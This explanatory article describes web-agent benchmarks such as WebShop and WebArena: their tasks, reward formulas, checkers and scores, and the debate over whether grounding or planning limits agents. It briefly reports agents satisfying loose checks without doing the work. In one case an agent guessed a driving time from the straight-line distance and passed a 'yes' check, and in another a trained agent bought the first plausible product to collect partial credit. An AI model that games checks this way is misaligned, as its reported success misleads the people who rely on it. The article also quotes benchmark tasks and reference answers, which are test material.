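# WebShop, WebArena and what limits the scores of web agents

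## How a web-agent benchmark works

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by issuing actions such as click, type and scroll. A web-agent benchmark is a test made up of tasks described in ordinary language, one or more websites on which to do them, and a way to decide whether each attempt worked. The usual result is a success rate, the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

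WebShop (2022) is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. WebArena (2023) has more varied tasks on working copies of several kinds of site, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service. Researchers mostly agree on how to score these tests, but they disagree about whether agents lose points because they struggle to find the right thing on a cluttered page or because they struggle to work out a sensible course of action.

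### One task from start to finish

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes a worked example in its instructions for language models. The task is to find the price of an HP inkjet fax machine, and the browser is already open at the office-electronics page of a mock shop. The agent's observation, meaning what it gets to see of the current page, is a text version of the page with a number in front of each item. Item 1744 is a link with the name of the machine, item 1749 is the text "$279.49", and item 1757 is an "Add to Cart" button. The product matches the task and the price is next to it, so the model issues a stop action with the answer $279.49. A checker, the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, then compares the answer with one that a person wrote beforehand.

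That attempt ends after one action. If the task had been to put the machine in the cart, the model would issue a click on item 1757, the shop would update the cart, and the agent would receive an observation of the changed page. The agent would choose its next action based on that observation, and repeat this until it stopped or ran out of steps. The checker would then have to check the cart's contents, since there would be no answer to compare.

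Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, write the loop as

$$a_t = \pi(s_t, T, \{a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}\})$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $a_t$ is its action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the current observation, $T$ is the task, and the set in braces holds the agent's earlier actions. Each action changes the website, which produces $s_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats. The formula includes earlier actions but not earlier pages, so an agent that needs a price it saw three pages ago must have stored it somewhere. WebArena's formal definition lets the agent use its past observations, but the baseline agents that Zhou and colleagues ran got only the current page, the task and the previous action.

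### What goes into a score

An attempt's trajectory is the record of its observations and actions. The step budget is the maximum number of actions allowed, which was 30 in the original WebArena experiments. Zhou and colleagues also ended an attempt early when the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same observation or produced three invalid actions in a row. A success counts the same whether it took 5 actions or 29.

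The harness is the software around the model. It includes the prompts, any memory, the code that turns a web page into an observation, and the set of allowed actions. Some harnesses also contain site knowledge, which is information about how a particular website works that the developers supply in advance. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent always tests the model and harness together. Even a trivial change to the harness can have a large effect. When Zhou and colleagues deleted one sentence from their prompt, which told the model to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible, GPT-4's score on WebArena rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. Comparisons between methods are therefore most informative when the rest of the setup stays fixed, as in *EvoDisco* (2026), where every method runs with the same model, agent loop and step budget.

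Some checkers read the agent's final answer, and others inspect the website. Anthropic gives the example of a flight booking, where the agent may end by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A checker can also be wrong, for example by marking a successful attempt as a failure, which is called a false negative.

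Scores also vary by chance, because the same model with the same harness may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate on a task will pass it three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

### What the agent sees

Observations come in three basic forms, and many harnesses mix them. One is page code, the HTML from which the browser builds the page. It is the most complete form but usually far too long. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 1,135 elements per page on real websites.

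The accessibility tree is a text outline of the page's elements and labels. Browsers generate it for screen readers and similar software, and according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, each entry has properties such as a name and a role ("link", "button"). The numbered list in the fax-machine example is an accessibility tree, with numbers added so that the agent can specify which element to click.

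A screenshot preserves the page's layout, colour and images, which the text forms tend to lose. But it has no built-in names or numbers for the controls, so the agent has to give coordinates, or the harness has to draw numbered boxes on the screenshot.

### Grounding, planning and instruction following

Grounding, in the broad sense, means connecting the words of an instruction, or an intended step, to the right content or control on the page. Element grounding is the narrower task of picking the right button, field or link for a step the agent has already chosen.

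Zheng and colleagues isolate the narrow sense of grounding with a truck-rental site. The task is to rent the truck with the lowest rate, and the model writes that the next step is to move the cursor over the "Find Your Truck" button and click. To carry this out, a browser needs an element, an operation (click, type, select) and sometimes a value to type. Simple text processing recovers the operation and the value fairly well, so the hard part is identifying the element. GPT-4V, the model they tested, often described the correct button but then chose the number of a different box on the annotated screenshot, which is purely an element-grounding error. *RealWebAssist* (2025) contrasts agent benchmarks with tests of element grounding alone, whose instructions name an element to click and involve no larger goal, such as a purchase.

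In one WebArena attempt, a GPT-4 agent made a different kind of error, one of broad grounding. It typed "DMV area" into a search box. The next observation showed those words already in the box, but the agent kept typing them until it reached the step limit. It chose the right control each time but missed what the text on the page meant for its task.

Planning means choosing an order of steps by weighing alternatives before acting. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018), a system trained on checkbox forms tended to press "Submit" before it had ticked all the required boxes. It could find the button but pressed it too early, probably because every demonstration in its training ended with "Submit" while the boxes varied, so it may never have weighed alternatives at all. Many web agents have no separate planning stage. *A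 Survey of WebAgents* (Ning, Liang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit planners, which first break the instruction into sub-tasks, from implicit ones, which go straight from the instruction and the page to the next action.

Instruction following means meeting the conditions stated in the task text. People also fail at this. When Zhou and colleagues had five computer science graduate students attempt WebArena tasks, some gave the travel distance instead of the travel time, or only a customer's name instead of the name and email address.

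Some failures fit more than one error category. Asked for the best-selling product of 2022, a GPT-4 agent in WebArena answered from a list on the store's homepage, which ranks items by recent purchases. It should have generated a sales report for that year. This could count as a grounding error (the agent matched "best-selling" to the wrong content), a planning error (it skipped the report) or an instruction-following error (it ignored "2022"). The choice can affect which type of error appears most common in a tally.

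Papers also define grounding and execution differently. Deng and colleagues place their work in a field that maps language onto "executable plans in a target environment", and grounding in that sense includes a lot of planning. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) divides an agent's work into high-level planning, low-level execution and replanning after something goes wrong. Low-level execution there covers the whole sequence of actions needed to reach a sub-goal, not just picking a page element.

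One way around the labelling problem is an oracle experiment, which replaces one part of the agent's work with the correct answer to see how much errors in that part lower the score. Zheng and colleagues did this by having people carry out the actions the model described.

### Four ways to build the test

**Small synthetic pages.** *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents act through low-level keyboard and mouse commands, along with MiniWoB, a set of miniature web tasks that Liu and colleagues extended in 2018 as MiniWoB++. Each task is a page of 160 by 210 pixels with a goal in text, and the agent receives +1 or −1 at the end. Pages this small let researchers change one factor at a time. One system that Liu and colleagues trained succeeded 98% of the time when it had to tick up to six boxes, and never when it had to tick between five and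 twelve. Success on these tasks is weak evidence that an agent can cope with a real page. Deng and colleagues counted an average of 28 elements on a MiniWoB++ page, against 1,135 on the real websites they used.

Some benchmarks are built from recorded human sessions. In one part of World of Bits, crowdworkers answered questions on real websites, and the researchers stored the web traffic as an offline copy. Mind2Web extended the idea to 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. At each step, the model sees a saved page and predicts the next action, which the checker compares with what the human did. This gives separate scores for element accuracy (the right element) and step success (the right element and the right operation), which a check at the end of the task can't provide. The model gets the correct history at every step, even after its own mistakes, so the test doesn't measure whether it can recover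 from them. A task counts as a success only if every step matches. On new tasks from websites it had seen in training, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 model got 52.0% of the steps and 5.2% of the tasks right.

Valid routes other than the recorded one count as errors. In *ScribeAgent* (2024), an agent lost credit for choosing an element that did the same thing as the recorded one but sat deeper in the page code. It also clicked on a text field before typing, where Mind2Web expects the typing straight away. Researchers still build tests this way. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,755 captured page states for 225 tasks, in which an action outside the recorded path leads nowhere.

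**Simulated and self-hosted sites.** These websites respond to whatever the agent does, and the checker looks at the result, so any route to the goal can count. WebShop is the simpler kind, a single purpose-built shop. WebArena runs full open-source web applications on the researchers' own machines. They can reset each site to the same starting state between runs, so two teams can give two agents the same test a year apart. The drawback is that agents see only a handful of sites, which developers can get to know well, and never encounter a CAPTCHA or a redesign.

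WebVoyager (2024) tests agents on live websites, which comes closest to real use. It has 643 tasks on 15 public websites, by the count in *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026), and either people or a language model judge the trajectories. Performance drifts as live content changes, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), so scores from different months do not come from quite the same test. Live testing also limits which tasks can be used. In their live trials, Zheng and colleagues left out tasks that needed a login and watched the agent to stop it from placing orders.

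*SGR-Bench* (2026) describes this history as a progression from controlled pages towards the public web. Realism did increase roughly in that order, but each move also lost something, usually repeatability or the ability to see which step went wrong.

### Two disputed claims

Some researchers think grounding limits web agents' scores more than planning does. Deng and colleagues suspected this in 2023, writing that language models could perhaps already break a task into steps but struggled to turn those steps into actions on a particular site. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues called element grounding a major bottleneck for GPT-4V. In March 2026, Aghzal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about low-level execution, using three small, cheap models, mainly gpt-5-nano. The three papers define the problem differently and cover different generations of model, so their agreement is weaker than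 it looks. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) also provides evidence on the other side. In that paper, an agent that planned in advance often left out essential steps or added needless ones, and did worse overall.

The other claim is that these benchmarks test instruction following more than deliberate planning under limited resources. On this view, *DeepPlanning* (2026) is a better test of such planning. Its tasks are multi-day trips and complicated purchases in which the agent has to satisfy several levels of constraints at once, and even state-of-the-art agents struggled with them. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey, also treats constraints, including limited resources, as part of planning, but it still lists WebShop, WebArena and Mind2Web as planning benchmarks. The disagreement is largely about whether breaking a goal into clicks counts as planning,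 or whether the agent must also manage a limited resource, such as money or time, that it could realistically spend badly.

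## The WebShop shopping task and its reward

Every WebShop task ends with a purchase, but the agent has no budget to manage, only a price limit in the instruction that the product either meets or doesn't. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted *WebShop* to have realistic language and a score that a program could calculate, so that agents could practise on thousands of tasks without a person judging each attempt.

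### The shop and its two actions

WebShop contains 1,181,436 real products copied from amazon.com in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. Crowdworkers wrote 12,087 instructions for finding products. Each worker saw a target product's title, category, attributes and buying options, and wrote a request that should lead a shopping assistant to the product without copying out the whole title. One instruction is to find black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have "puffy soles" and cost less than 90 dollars.

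Options are choices on the product page, such as size or colour, and the agent sees them as buttons. An attribute is a short phrase describing the product, such as "waterproof", and the agent never sees the list of attributes. The researchers used statistics to extract candidate phrases from the product text, removed the unreadable and vague ones by hand, and kept 670. The sneaker request is based on the attributes "waterproof" and "soft sole". The agent has to infer from the title and description whether a shoe has them, and the seller may have worded them differently.

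WebShop has four types of page: a search page, a results page, an item page for each product, and item-detail pages with the longer description. On the search page the agent types a query, and on the other pages it clicks a button, such as a product title, a size, "Next page" or "Buy". It reads a stripped-down text version of the page and picks the button by name from a list. So WebShop involves little grounding in the narrow sense of locating page elements, and most of the difficulty is broad grounding, such as recognising that "puffy soles" and "soft sole" mean the same thing.

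The search engine ranks products by the words they share with the query and returns the top 50, ten to a page. When the researchers used the whole instruction as the query, the target product appeared on the first page nearly a third of the time and was missing from all 50 results more than half the time. A good shopper therefore has to rewrite the request, check the results and often search again. The researchers recorded more than 1,600 sessions of people doing this, both to train agents and to measure how well people do.

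### The reward formula

When the agent clicks "Buy", a program compares the purchase with the instruction and the target product, and returns a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{m_a + m_o + p}{n_a + n_o + 1}$$

The instruction asks for $n_a$ attributes and $n_o$ options. The purchased product has $m_a$ of those attributes, and the agent selected $m_o$ of those options. The last term in the numerator, $p$, is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the total number of conditions, counting the price limit as one.

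The multiplier $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward for products that meet the other requirements but are the wrong type. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which could both be cruelty-free, non-GMO and sold in packs of two. The program compares the nouns in the two product titles, along with the product categories, and sets $r_{\text{type}}$ to 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0. The published rule for 0.5 looks like a misprint, because read literally it halves the reward in the best case, when the titles overlap and both category checks match. Human experts averaged 94.4 out of 100 on type, which would be impossible if the best matches scored only 0.5.

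Suppose an agent working on the sneaker task buys a waterproof, soft-soled pair for 60 dollars but selects plain black. It has matched two attributes out of two, no options out of one, and the price condition. If the type is right, the reward is

$$r = 1 \cdot \frac{2 + 0 + 1}{2 + 1 + 1} = 0.75$$

A reward of 0.75 isn't a success, because WebShop counts an attempt as successful only when $r = 1$. The task score, reported separately, is the average reward multiplied by 100. The same shoes in the right colour for 95 dollars would also earn 0.75, since exceeding the price limit lowers the reward by the same amount as missing one option.

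A cheaper match earns no extra reward. Shoes at 60 dollars and at 89 dollars get the same reward, so an agent has no reason to compare prices once it has found a match under the limit. The limit is always above the target product's price, so the target always qualifies, but other products can earn the full reward too. The formula also has no term for the number of steps, which is one reason to doubt that these tasks test planning under limited resources.

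### Where the first agents lost points

The simplest agent in the 2022 experiments always searched for the exact text of the instruction and bought the first result without selecting any options. It succeeded on 9.6% of the 500 test instructions. The agent with the highest success rate, 29.1%, learned by imitating human sessions. Human experts reached 59.6%.

The imitation agent combined two language models, both tiny by current standards. BART learned to write search queries from 1,421 human examples, and BERT learned to choose buttons from 9,558 human clicks. The researchers then trained the agent in the shop with reinforcement learning, using the reward as feedback. Its average reward rose, but its success rate fell slightly to 28.7%.

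The component scores below, all out of 100, give the average share of requested attributes, options and price limits that each agent met, and its average type reward.

| Agent (2022) | Success rate | Task score | Attributes | Options | Type | Price | Pages visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 9.6% | 45.6 | 66.6 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 3.0 |
| Imitation | 29.1% | 59.9 | 69.3 | 45.2 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 9.4 |
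| Imitation, then practice | 28.7% | 62.4 | 74.0 | 38.9 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 4.5 |
| Human experts | 59.6% | 82.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 11.3 |

The fixed rule is a useful baseline. It never reads a product description, yet it gets most of the points for attributes, type and price because a word-matching search returns roughly the right kind of product. An agent can therefore reach a task score in the 40s without any understanding. The rule never selects an option, so its successes must have come from instructions that didn't ask for one.

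The trained agents trail people most on choosing options. The imitation agent scored 28.7 points below the experts on options, and 8 to 14 points below them on each of the other components. Yao and colleagues attribute the option errors to wording, since option labels are often noisy paraphrases of the instruction. Finding the control can't be the main problem, because selecting an option takes one click on a named button.

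Reinforcement learning lowered the option score. Afterward, the agent opened exactly one product per task and usually bought it straight away. Partial credit probably encouraged this, because buying the first plausible product earns most of the reward.

One of the published examples has both problems. The instruction is to buy white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. A human shopper searched once, saw nothing suitable, and then searched for "66 x 66 blackout shades", because product listings tend to abbreviate words like "inches" and "width". The shopper then selected the right size and colour and got the full reward. The trained agent miscopied the width as 65 inches, opened one product and bought it without selecting any options, and got a reward of 0.2.

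The human figures have problems too. The "experts" were the best 7 of 13 crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test, and individual success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%. Yao and colleagues found that the weaker workers were often impatient and bought the first item they opened.

### The oracle experiment on choosing

Yao and colleagues ran an oracle experiment to separate the effects of poor searches from those of poor product choices. Their oracle takes a search query, opens every product in the results, tries the available options and buys whatever gives the highest reward. It can do this because it has access to the hidden attributes and the reward function. One attempt takes more than a hundred steps. The researchers ran it on the 500 test instructions with four sources of queries.

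| Source of the query | Success with the shopper's own choices | Success with the oracle's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction text, as in the fixed rule | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| Imitation agent's query | 29.1% | 57.6% |
| Human expert's first query | – | 57.9% |
| Human expert's last query | 59.6% | 61.0% |

Having an oracle choose perfectly roughly doubled the imitation agent's success rate and raised the fixed rule's more than fivefold. Better queries helped much less. With the oracle choosing, using an expert's final query instead of the raw instruction text added only 8.4 points. In a later run by WebShop's developers, the oracle tried every combination of options and reached success rates of 84% to 88% for the same four sources, so bad queries can account for even fewer of the failures.

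The oracle result is good evidence that the 2022 agents lost more reward through poor choices than through poor searches. It is weaker evidence about grounding and planning, because the oracle removes several kinds of error at once, including misreading descriptions and buying too early. An agent that didn't recognise "soft sole" and an agent that stopped after one product would both do much better with the oracle's choices, even though the first has a reading problem and the second an exploration problem.

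Larger language models had the same weakness a year later. In *BOLAA*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested 15 models in several agent designs on 900 WebShop instructions. They recorded the reward and whether the target product ever appeared in the agent's search results. The best combination found the target in 41% of tasks. In the simplest design, Llama-2-70b found it in 33% of tasks and gpt-3.5-turbo in 39%, but Llama-2-70b's average reward was 0.012 and gpt-3.5-turbo's was 0.506. The two models searched about equally well, so nearly all of the difference in reward arose after the search. A reward as low as 0.012 may also mean that the model often failed to produce a valid click or to buy anything, which would be a more basic failure than misreading a product page.

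Liu, Yao and colleagues also sorted the instructions by the number of attributes each asked for. Reward fell as the number rose, but stopped falling after four. Longer instructions are harder to satisfy, but they give the search engine more words to match, which makes the target easier to find.

### From the simulated shop to Amazon

Yao and colleagues also tried their agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites, with no further training, and scored 100 purchases on each by hand. The imitation agent succeeded 27% of the time on Amazon and 21% on eBay, against 29.1% in WebShop. People succeeded 65% of the time on Amazon and 40% on eBay. The fixed rule did twice as well on Amazon (19%) as in WebShop, probably because Amazon has a better search engine. Both trained agents still scored lowest on the options component.

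However, a script converted each Amazon page into WebShop's plain text format for the agents and turned their choices back into web addresses. Their clicks on options and "Buy" never reached the real site. The experiment therefore fairly tests whether skill at matching products carries over to a different shop, but not whether the agents could navigate an ordinary commercial page.

### Faults in the reward

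The formula gives credit for an attribute or option only when it matches exactly. To see how much this matters, Yao and colleagues re-scored 200 human purchases by hand, half from average workers and half from experts. They kept the formula but accepted synonyms, so a purchase got the point if the instruction asked for "lightweight" and the description had only "easy carry". A shopper who picked blue when cyan was available still got no credit.

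The hand score was never lower than the automatic one. The difference was small for average workers (76.3 against 74.9) but larger for experts (89.9 against 81.5), so the reward seems to undervalue good shoppers more than mediocre ones. This affects success rates more than average rewards, because one unrecognised synonym can make a success count as a failure. The 59.6% success rate for human experts is therefore probably too low.

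Some instructions are flawed too. Attributes can be so generic ("easy to use") that they rule out very little, while some options are so specific that they identify the product. Yao and colleagues mention an option labelled "d17(dedicated right, back)", which an agent could use to find the product while ignoring the rest of the request. Pictures don't count towards the reward. Under the guidelines for human shoppers, socks that look blue in the photo don't match a request for blue socks unless the text mentions the colour. Removing the images from the imitation agent's input lowered its success rate only slightly, from 29.0% to 28.4%.

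Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, in *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, proposed a second version of WebShop to fix some of its problems. Their new reward function recognises synonyms and similar word forms. On the expert purchases, it raised the automatic score from 81.5 to 87.7, close to the 89.9 from human scoring. They also asked 75 people what the shop lacked, and the most common requests were customer reviews, similar products and answers to frequent questions. To reduce the need for human labelling, they trained a language model to tag products with attributes. It was right 72.2% of the time.

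*ExpeL* (2023) and *AutoGuide* (2024) still use the original formula, which scores purchases with exact matching. The original code also draws product prices and price limits at random from a range, so the same task can differ between runs. *ExpeL* replaces these random draws with averages.

### WebShop in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use WebShop to train agents and to compare methods for building them, often on a small share of the tasks. *AutoGuide* follows two earlier projects and tests on only 100 tasks. The step limit also varies: *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025), which compares ways of giving agents a memory, allows 15 steps, and other work allows 40. The task score isn't always on the same scale either. *T$^2$PO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, multiplies the average reward by 10 instead of 100 and adds separate scores for title, type,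 attributes and options.

The catalogue size can also differ. The public code from Yao and colleagues loads only 1,000 products by default, and searching these is much easier than searching 1.18 million. A WebShop result is hard to interpret without knowing the catalogue size, the number of tasks and the step budget.

Those warnings apply to the success rates below, which come from two papers. The first five rows are from *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), and the last two are from *M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which used 200 instructions.

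| Model | Setup | Step budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Prompt only | 15 | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompt only | 15 | 18.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Prompt only | 15 | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Prompt only, then after training in WebShop | 15 | 5.2%, then 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt only, then after training in WebShop | 15 | 7.8%, then 78.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Memory of earlier attempts, no training | 40 | 56.5% |
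| Qwen3-14B | Memory of earlier attempts, no training | 40 | 68.2% |

A model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained in the shop does about four times as well as a model with 397 billion that wasn't. The small model is very unlikely to be the better general reasoner, so the difference must come largely from learning how this shop's search engine behaves, how its sellers phrase their options and what the reward counts as a match. None of the large models in the table is among the strongest of late 2026, so their scores are also a poor guide to what the best current models could do without such training.

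WebShop suits this kind of training because different attempts often reach the same pages. Only about 12% of steps led to a page that no other step shared. Wang and colleagues have a model try each task eight times, then average the outcomes of all attempts that passed through the same page to estimate how promising that page is. An action gets credit for how much it improves the agent's position, even if the attempt later fails. The researchers also changed the reward that may have hurt the 2022 agent. In training, a fully successful purchase earned 10 points and any failed one, including a near match, earned 0.

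The *M-Plan* agent learns from experience without changing the model. After each task, it stores what it did and whether it worked, then uses similar past tasks to write a list of milestones and tips for the next one. Liu, Yuan and colleagues compared four memory systems with the same Qwen3-14B model and found success rates from 28.2% to 68.2%. With *M-Plan*, Qwen3-14B also beat the larger Qwen3-32B.

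Most failures in these tests were wrong purchases made early, much like those of the 2022 agent that bought the first product it opened. Successful attempts with *M-Plan* averaged between five and six steps, so the 40-step budget rarely stopped an agent.

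## The WebArena tasks, websites and checks

WebArena also has a shop, stocked with product data from WebShop, but shopping is a small part of the benchmark. An agent can log in as a customer with two years of past orders, or as the owner of a different shop who can edit its products and delete its reviews. Zhou and colleagues chose the kinds of site by sorting about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They built one site for each of the four most common categories, which were online shopping, discussion forums, software collaboration and content management. This choice reflects the habits of computer science researchers, and they acknowledge that an average user may not know what a merge request is (a proposal to add code to a project).

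### The websites

| Site | Software | Contents | Who the agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Adobe Magento | About 90,000 products in more than 300 categories | A customer with over 35 past orders |
| Shop administration | Magento's admin portal | Magento's own sample data | A shop owner who can change everything |
| Forum | Postmill, an open-source Reddit lookalike | 127,390 posts in 95 forums | An active member with many posts |
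| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 projects and over 1,000 contributors' accounts | The maintainer of several popular projects |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | The north-eastern United States | – |
| Encyclopedia | Kiwix | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 | – |

WebArena also includes a calculator, a scratchpad for notes, and copies of the user manuals for GitLab and the shop software. Stored cookies log the agent in automatically, so it rarely needs passwords. Zhou and colleagues added forums for north-eastern cities so that a task could involve both the map and the forum site.

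Each site runs in a Docker container, a package holding a program and all its data. To undo an agent's changes, a researcher deletes the container and starts a new one from the original package, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Zhou and colleagues thought many tasks wouldn't need a reset because they only read information. According to *v1.0.0*, the documentation for a revised edition of the benchmark by the software company ServiceNow, the original task files have a field for requesting a reset, which is set to "false" in every task.

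In *WebArena-Pro*, a successor benchmark, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's changes to a WebArena site remain when the next task starts and can contaminate later results. A score can therefore depend on the order of the tasks and on how often the researchers reset the sites, which papers don't always report.

### Templates and tasks

Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves. They wanted goals that take more than one or two actions, so "post a greeting message on science subreddit" was acceptable and "click the science subreddit" wasn't. They also encouraged unusual constraints, such as making a new Reddit account identical to the user's GitLab one. They could ask ChatGPT for ideas.

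Each task is a template with its blanks filled in. One template, listed in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (2024), is a question about how long it takes to walk from place A to place B and then drive to place C. The benchmark has 241 templates and 812 tasks, or about 3.3 tasks per template. Tasks from the same template usually need the same method, so the benchmark is less varied than 812 unrelated tasks would be.

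Tasks from the same template can still differ a lot in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" means copying one project into the user's account, which takes a few clicks, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires finding every project Facebook owns and forking each one. Zhou and colleagues looked at 61 templates on which the models had some success. GPT-4 solved every task in only four of them, and GPT-3.5 did so in none.

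The tasks fall into three categories. Information-seeking tasks have a text answer, such as the date when the user last bought shampoo. In site-navigation tasks, the agent has to reach a particular page, such as the one for the best-rated ergonomic chair. In the remaining tasks, the agent has to change something on a site, for example by creating a GitLab project or deleting a scammer's reviews.

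WebArena's showcase task requires the agent to look up Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, find them on the map, work out an efficient route between them, and write the route into a file on GitLab. This is planning in the full sense, because the agent has to compare different orders of visiting the museums before it picks one. Most of the published examples are simpler, and their instructions specify most of the decisions.

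### What the agent can see and do

A WebArena observation consists of the page's address, a list of open tabs and the content of the current tab. Researchers choose whether the agent gets that content as page code, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, and whether to include the whole page or only the part that fits in the browser window. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents the accessibility tree.

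| Group | Action | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Page | click | Clicks an element |
| | hover | Moves the pointer over an element |
| | type | Types text into a field, then presses Enter unless told not to |
| | press | Presses a key combination, such as Ctrl+V |
| | scroll | Moves the page up or down |
| | noop | Does nothing |
| Tabs | new_tab, tab_focus, tab_close | Opens a tab, switches to one, or closes the current one |
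| Address | goto | Opens a given web address |
| | go_back, go_forward | Moves through the browsing history |
| End | stop | Ends the attempt, with an answer if the task needs one |

WebArena also accepts screen coordinates, but its original agents chose from numbered elements, so they didn't need to know where an element was on the screen. This required less element grounding than working from a plain screenshot.

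The 30-action limit seems generous for most tasks. The students who attempted WebArena tasks averaged 110 seconds per task, and few people would need more than 30 actions in that time unless they got lost. The limit matters more for repetitive tasks like the Facebook one, and for agents that wander. It doesn't force an agent to choose between good uses of its steps.

### Five kinds of check

WebArena scores every attempt 0 or 1, without the partial credit that WebShop gives. Three checks compare the agent's answer with a reference answer, and two test where the agent went or what it changed.

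| Check | The attempt passes if | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The answer is identical to the reference | The customer with the most cancellations: "Samantha Jones" |
| Must-include | The answer contains every required piece of text | The name and email address that go with a phone number |
| Fuzzy match | A language model judges that the answer means the same as the reference | Walking takes 2h58min and driving 21min |
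| Final address | The browser ends on the expected page | GitLab's list of merge requests assigned to the user |
| Program | A script finds the required content on the site | A new post in the New York forum |

**Exact match** suits short answers with one obvious form. By its definition, an agent that answers "The customer is Samantha Jones" would fail.

**Must-include** checks only whether the answer contains the required text. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reproduces an agent's reply to a question about whether a person can drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The answer only had to contain "yes". The agent couldn't get a route from the map site, so it calculated the straight-line distance, about 21.7 km, estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes and answered yes. It met the requirement without completing the lookup that the task was meant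 to test.

**Fuzzy match** is meant to accept different wordings of the same fact. A version of GPT-4 gets the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, with instructions to help a teacher grade a student. It labels the answer "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only "correct" earns the point. Zhou and colleagues used this check for 82 tasks, 49 of which have a date or a length of time as the answer. They read 40 of the model's grades and agreed with 39. The model also graded 1,800 computer-generated pairs of dates and durations without error, but that test was easy because the wrong answers were random dates and times rather than the near misses a real agent would produce. The 40 grades they read are better evidence, though the sample is small.

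The **final-address** check compares the address of the page where the agent finishes with a stored address. In the merge-request example, the address must include the user's name as a filter, so the agent has to get GitLab to show the filtered list. An agent that reads the same information on another page would not pass.

The **program** check first uses a locator to fetch the relevant content from the site through a database query, a request to the site's API or a line of JavaScript that reads the page. It then tests that content with exact match or must-include.

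Two people wrote each reference answer, and a third settled disagreements. Three of the researchers wrote the checking programs, which required carrying out each task in full. Some mistakes remained, so *WebArena Verified* audits and repairs the full set of 812 tasks.

### A question: from MIT to Logan airport

Task 80 asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* reports the reference answer as 63 minutes.

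The agent starts with the map. In the sample observation from Zhou and colleagues' prompt, the map page has a search box, a "Go" button and a link labelled "Find directions between two points". Clicking the link opens a form for the start and the destination. For a similar task about driving from a hotel to an arena, *Plan-and-Act* (2025) gives a plan to open this form, enter the starting point and destination, request the route and read off the time.

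For task 80, the agent has to do this twice. It requests the walking route from MIT to Harvard and reads the time. It then changes the start to Harvard, the destination to the airport and the mode to driving, and reads the new time. It adds the two times and issues the stop action with the total. This takes about ten actions if nothing goes wrong.

The instruction fixes the order of the trip and both modes of travel, so there is little to plan. Broad grounding matters more, since the agent has to notice whether the map shows a walking or a driving time and pick the right "Harvard University" from the search results. Memory is also a problem because the original agents couldn't look back at earlier pages. They would lose the walking time when the driving route loaded unless they had saved it in the scratchpad.

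Zhou and colleagues' example of a travel-time question uses fuzzy match, so this task very likely does too. If so, "1 hour 3 minutes" should pass. An agent that reported only the driving time, or drove both legs, would get 0, even if the grading model rated its answer "partially correct".

### A change: asking about cars in New York

The second task is to post a question, "whether I need a car in NYC". The instruction doesn't specify a site or a forum. The agent has to choose the discussion site, find the New York forum among the 95 available, open the form for a new post, write a title and some text, and submit it. Any answer it gives with the stop action is irrelevant.

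The checker then finds the address of the new post from the last state of the attempt, opens the page and extracts the text. The score is 1 if the address contains "/f/nyc", which shows that the post is in the right forum, and the text contains "a car in NYC".

A post with the text "Do I need a car in NYC?" passes. The same question fails if the agent posts it in a travel forum, even if that is a sensible choice. "Is it worth having a car in New York City?" also fails, because the words don't match. A post saying that nobody needs a car in NYC would pass, although it doesn't ask anything. The test is therefore a good check of whether the agent used the forum correctly, but a weaker check of whether it wrote what the user wanted.

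After the verdict, the post stays on the forum until someone resets the site.

### The 2023 results

Zhou and colleagues tested three language models, each with two worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 did best, completing 117 of the 812 tasks (14.41%). People completed 78.24%. In *ColorBrowserAgent*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached 71.2% with GPT-5 and the same 30-step limit, so the figures below are out of date as scores.

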